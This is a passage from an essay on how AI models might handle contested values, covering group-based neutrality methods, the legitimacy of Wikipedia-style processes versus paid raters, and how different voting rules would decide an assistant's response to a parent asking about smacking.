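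Stray and colleagues suggest finding the sides by grouping people statistically. With *k* sides, any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population is guaranteed to be represented. The people who think eating meat is wrong would need ten sides for that guarantee, but Stray thinks three to five may be the practical limit. Unlike due weight, which is based on publications, this method counts people.

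Factual errors are a more serious problem. Suppose one answer says plainly that vaccines do not cause autism, and it gets approval from 90% of people who accept this but only 20% of those who reject it. Another answer calls the evidence mixed and gets 50% approval from each group. Both answers are on the Pareto frontier, and the misleading one wins because the two groups approve of it equally. Stray and colleagues tested only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. They expect people's objections to misleading arguments to push answers towards accuracy, but they have not tested this. On the shape of the Earth, Stray would usually leave out the flat-Earth case, but would include it if the user believes it or an important policy depends on it.

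People could also lie about what they approve of. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues raise this concern about human ratings of AI answers in general in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Social choice is the study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. In the Berkeley study, answers written for the conservative side scored 0.74 with conservatives and 0.48 with liberals, a gap of 0.26. If the only choice were between the conservative answer and the balanced one, conservatives could make the conservative answer win by scoring the balanced answer 0.40 instead of 0.68, which would widen the balanced answer's gap to 0.29. Study participants have little reason to do this, but campaigners might have a strong one if their ratings shaped an assistant that millions of people use.

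### Who may set the rules

Someone has to choose the procedure, whether it is Wikipedia's policy or equal approval. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel (2020) argues that even a person who had found the true moral theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else of it, and that building AI on that theory would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles.

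Wikipedia has a good claim to fairness in this sense. Editors argue in public, the site records every change, and almost anyone can reopen a question. Research that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite describes neutrality on Wikipedia as a process more than an end result. For example, editors rewrote the 39 facts in the article on clean coal technology 142 times over three years. On this view, the editors don't need to be a representative sample. People accept rulings from courts that aren't representative if the judges hear both sides, give reasons and allow appeals.

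The usual alternative is for developers to pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model on their choices. This is much less open, because a user can't look up who the raters were or challenge their decisions. Conitzer and colleagues also object that when the raters disagree, this training combines their judgements in a way that is opaque or flawed.

The opposing view is that volunteers have no standing to set norms for people who never chose them. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone an AI system affects and suggest that, if asking them all is impractical, a representative group could be selected, as in citizens' assemblies, or people could elect representatives. Wikipedia's editors selected themselves, and most are men. Gabriel reports a similar complaint that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had too little part in 84 published codes of AI ethics.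 The right to reopen a discussion does little for a parent in Lagos who has no time to edit and has never heard of a talk page.

The case for an open process seems stronger for writing an encyclopedia than for choosing a model's values. Editors can agree on how to describe the dispute over smacking without deciding what an assistant should tell a parent. Copying their rules into a prompt also omits most of the process. When a model applies the neutrality rule in a private chat, opponents can't revert its answer, and nobody outside the chat can see how it weighed the two sides.

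A developer could restore some of this by publishing the rules, releasing examples of how the model applies them and letting a representative panel revise them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) likewise treats alignment as finding fair principles for including people's different values. The panel would give people who don't edit Wikipedia a say, although the developer would still choose how to run it.

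### When the model has to act

Suppose a parent asks an assistant how to smack a child without causing injury. The assistant can explain, decline, or explain and advise against it. As with the agent ordering lunch, a neutral account of the debate doesn't settle which it should do. In practice, declining favours people who think smacking is wrong, and explaining favours those who think it is acceptable.

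Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025) concludes that true political neutrality is impossible and offers eight ways to approximate it. Stray agrees that AI systems can't be free of values and notes that developers already train them to avoid harm.

A representative panel could vote on what the assistant should do, but the result might depend on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, which would look like this for the parent's question:

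| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Explain | Decline | Explain and advise against |
| 4 | Explain | Explain and advise against | Decline |
| 9 | Decline | Explain and advise against | Explain |
| 4 | Explain and advise against | Explain | Decline |
| 2 | Explain and advise against | Decline | Explain |

- If a first choice earns two points and a second choice one, "explain and advise against" wins with 25 points. "Decline" gets 24 and "explain" gets 20.
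- If the option with the fewest first choices drops out and its voters move to their next choice, "explain" beats "decline" by 12 to 11.
- In head-to-head votes, "explain" beats "decline" 12–11, "decline" beats "explain and advise against" 13–10, and that option beats "explain" 15–8. A method called ranked pairs breaks the circle by ignoring the narrowest result, so "decline" wins.

These are all standard methods applied to the same panel opinions. Someone still has to choose one before the panel can settle anything.

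Gabriel looks for principles that people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. Such people would probably want AI to be safe, to avoid actions that benefit nobody, and perhaps to leave room for human control. Human rights are another widely shared standard, but the rights with the broadest support mainly forbid things and give little help in choosing among the actions they allow. Principles this general would stop an assistant from helping someone injure a child, but people who disagree about smacking would disagree about how the principles apply to it.

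Giving advice is difficult for the same reason. A parent who has read both sides and asks "So what should I do?" gains little from another balanced summary. The assistant could ask what happened, how old the child is and what the parent believes about discipline, then help the parent reach a decision that fits those beliefs. Using the parent as the value source works well for many personal choices, but here the child bears the consequences and has no part in the conversation. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that small children may need someone else to represent them when people choose an AI system's values.
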